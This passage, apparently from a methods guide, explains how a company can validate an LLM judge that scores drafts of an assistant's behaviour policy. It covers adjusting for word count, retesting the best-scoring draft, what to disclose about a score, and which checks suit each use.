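The score should also predict correct actions better than word count does, and adding it to word count should improve the prediction. Suppose word count correlates at 0.4 with correct actions and at 0.6 with the score. Adjusting for word count then lowers the correlation between the score and correct actions from 0.5 to 0.35, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.70. Because that interval includes zero, the company could not claim that the score adds any information about behaviour beyond word count, and it should not use the score to predict behaviour.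 The scorer might still be useful, because 20 drafts are too few to rule that out.

The company can still use the behaviour results to choose a draft, but it should retest that draft on new scenarios. If all twenty drafts truly led to correct actions 80% of the time, and the scenario results were independent, the luckiest draft would probably score about 90% on its 50 scenarios.

### What to disclose, and which tests each use needs

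Anyone who publishes a score, or passes it to a manager who didn't run the tests, should state:

- the intended use, and the date and version of the policy
- the items, prompt, scale and settings, with the model's exact identifier and the dates of access, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) records for its closed models
- how much scores vary between runs, models and prompt wordings, and the smallest gap that counts as a difference
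- the results of edits that should change the score and edits that should not
- who the experts were, what they read and how well they agreed with one another
- the scorer's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and whether anyone has corrected the score, as Fiedler recommends
- how well length or other surface features alone predict the same expert ratings or behaviour, a comparison that Chen and colleagues also ask for
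- what happened to the scores of a fixed set of texts after each change of model version, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes in its checklist for studies that label texts with models.

Publishing the items makes it easier for drafters to write to them, so the company should keep some of its scenarios private.

Not every use needs the whole plan:

| Test | Prompting discussion | Ranking drafts | Approving a draft |
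|---|---|---|---|
| Items with quotations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed scorer | Record the version | Yes | Yes, and recheck after updates |
| Repeats across models and prompts | Optional | Yes, to find the smallest meaningful gap | Yes, especially near the threshold |
| Paired edits | A few, to see what the scorer overlooks | Yes | Yes |
| Blind expert ratings | Check a sample of remarks and look for missed defects | Compare the order | Compare passes and failures |
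| 50 scenarios per draft | No | If the ranking is meant to predict behaviour | Yes |
| Comparison with length | No | Yes | Yes |

A drafting team that wants scores to prompt discussion can start using them after a day of checking the scorer, provided it doesn't take a high score to mean that the draft has no problems. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly accepts that models' ratings may replace people's when the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined. It keeps expert ratings as the standard for normative judgements, such as whether something is safe.

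Once the company has run the scenarios on the twenty drafts, the score adds little to the decision about which to approve, because the company has already seen how the assistant behaves under each one. The score would save work only on later drafts that the company approves without running the scenarios. People who write those drafts may know what the scorer rewards, so the company should still test a random sample of the drafts that pass. If the assistant behaves worse under them than the scores predicted, the company should stop approving drafts by score.
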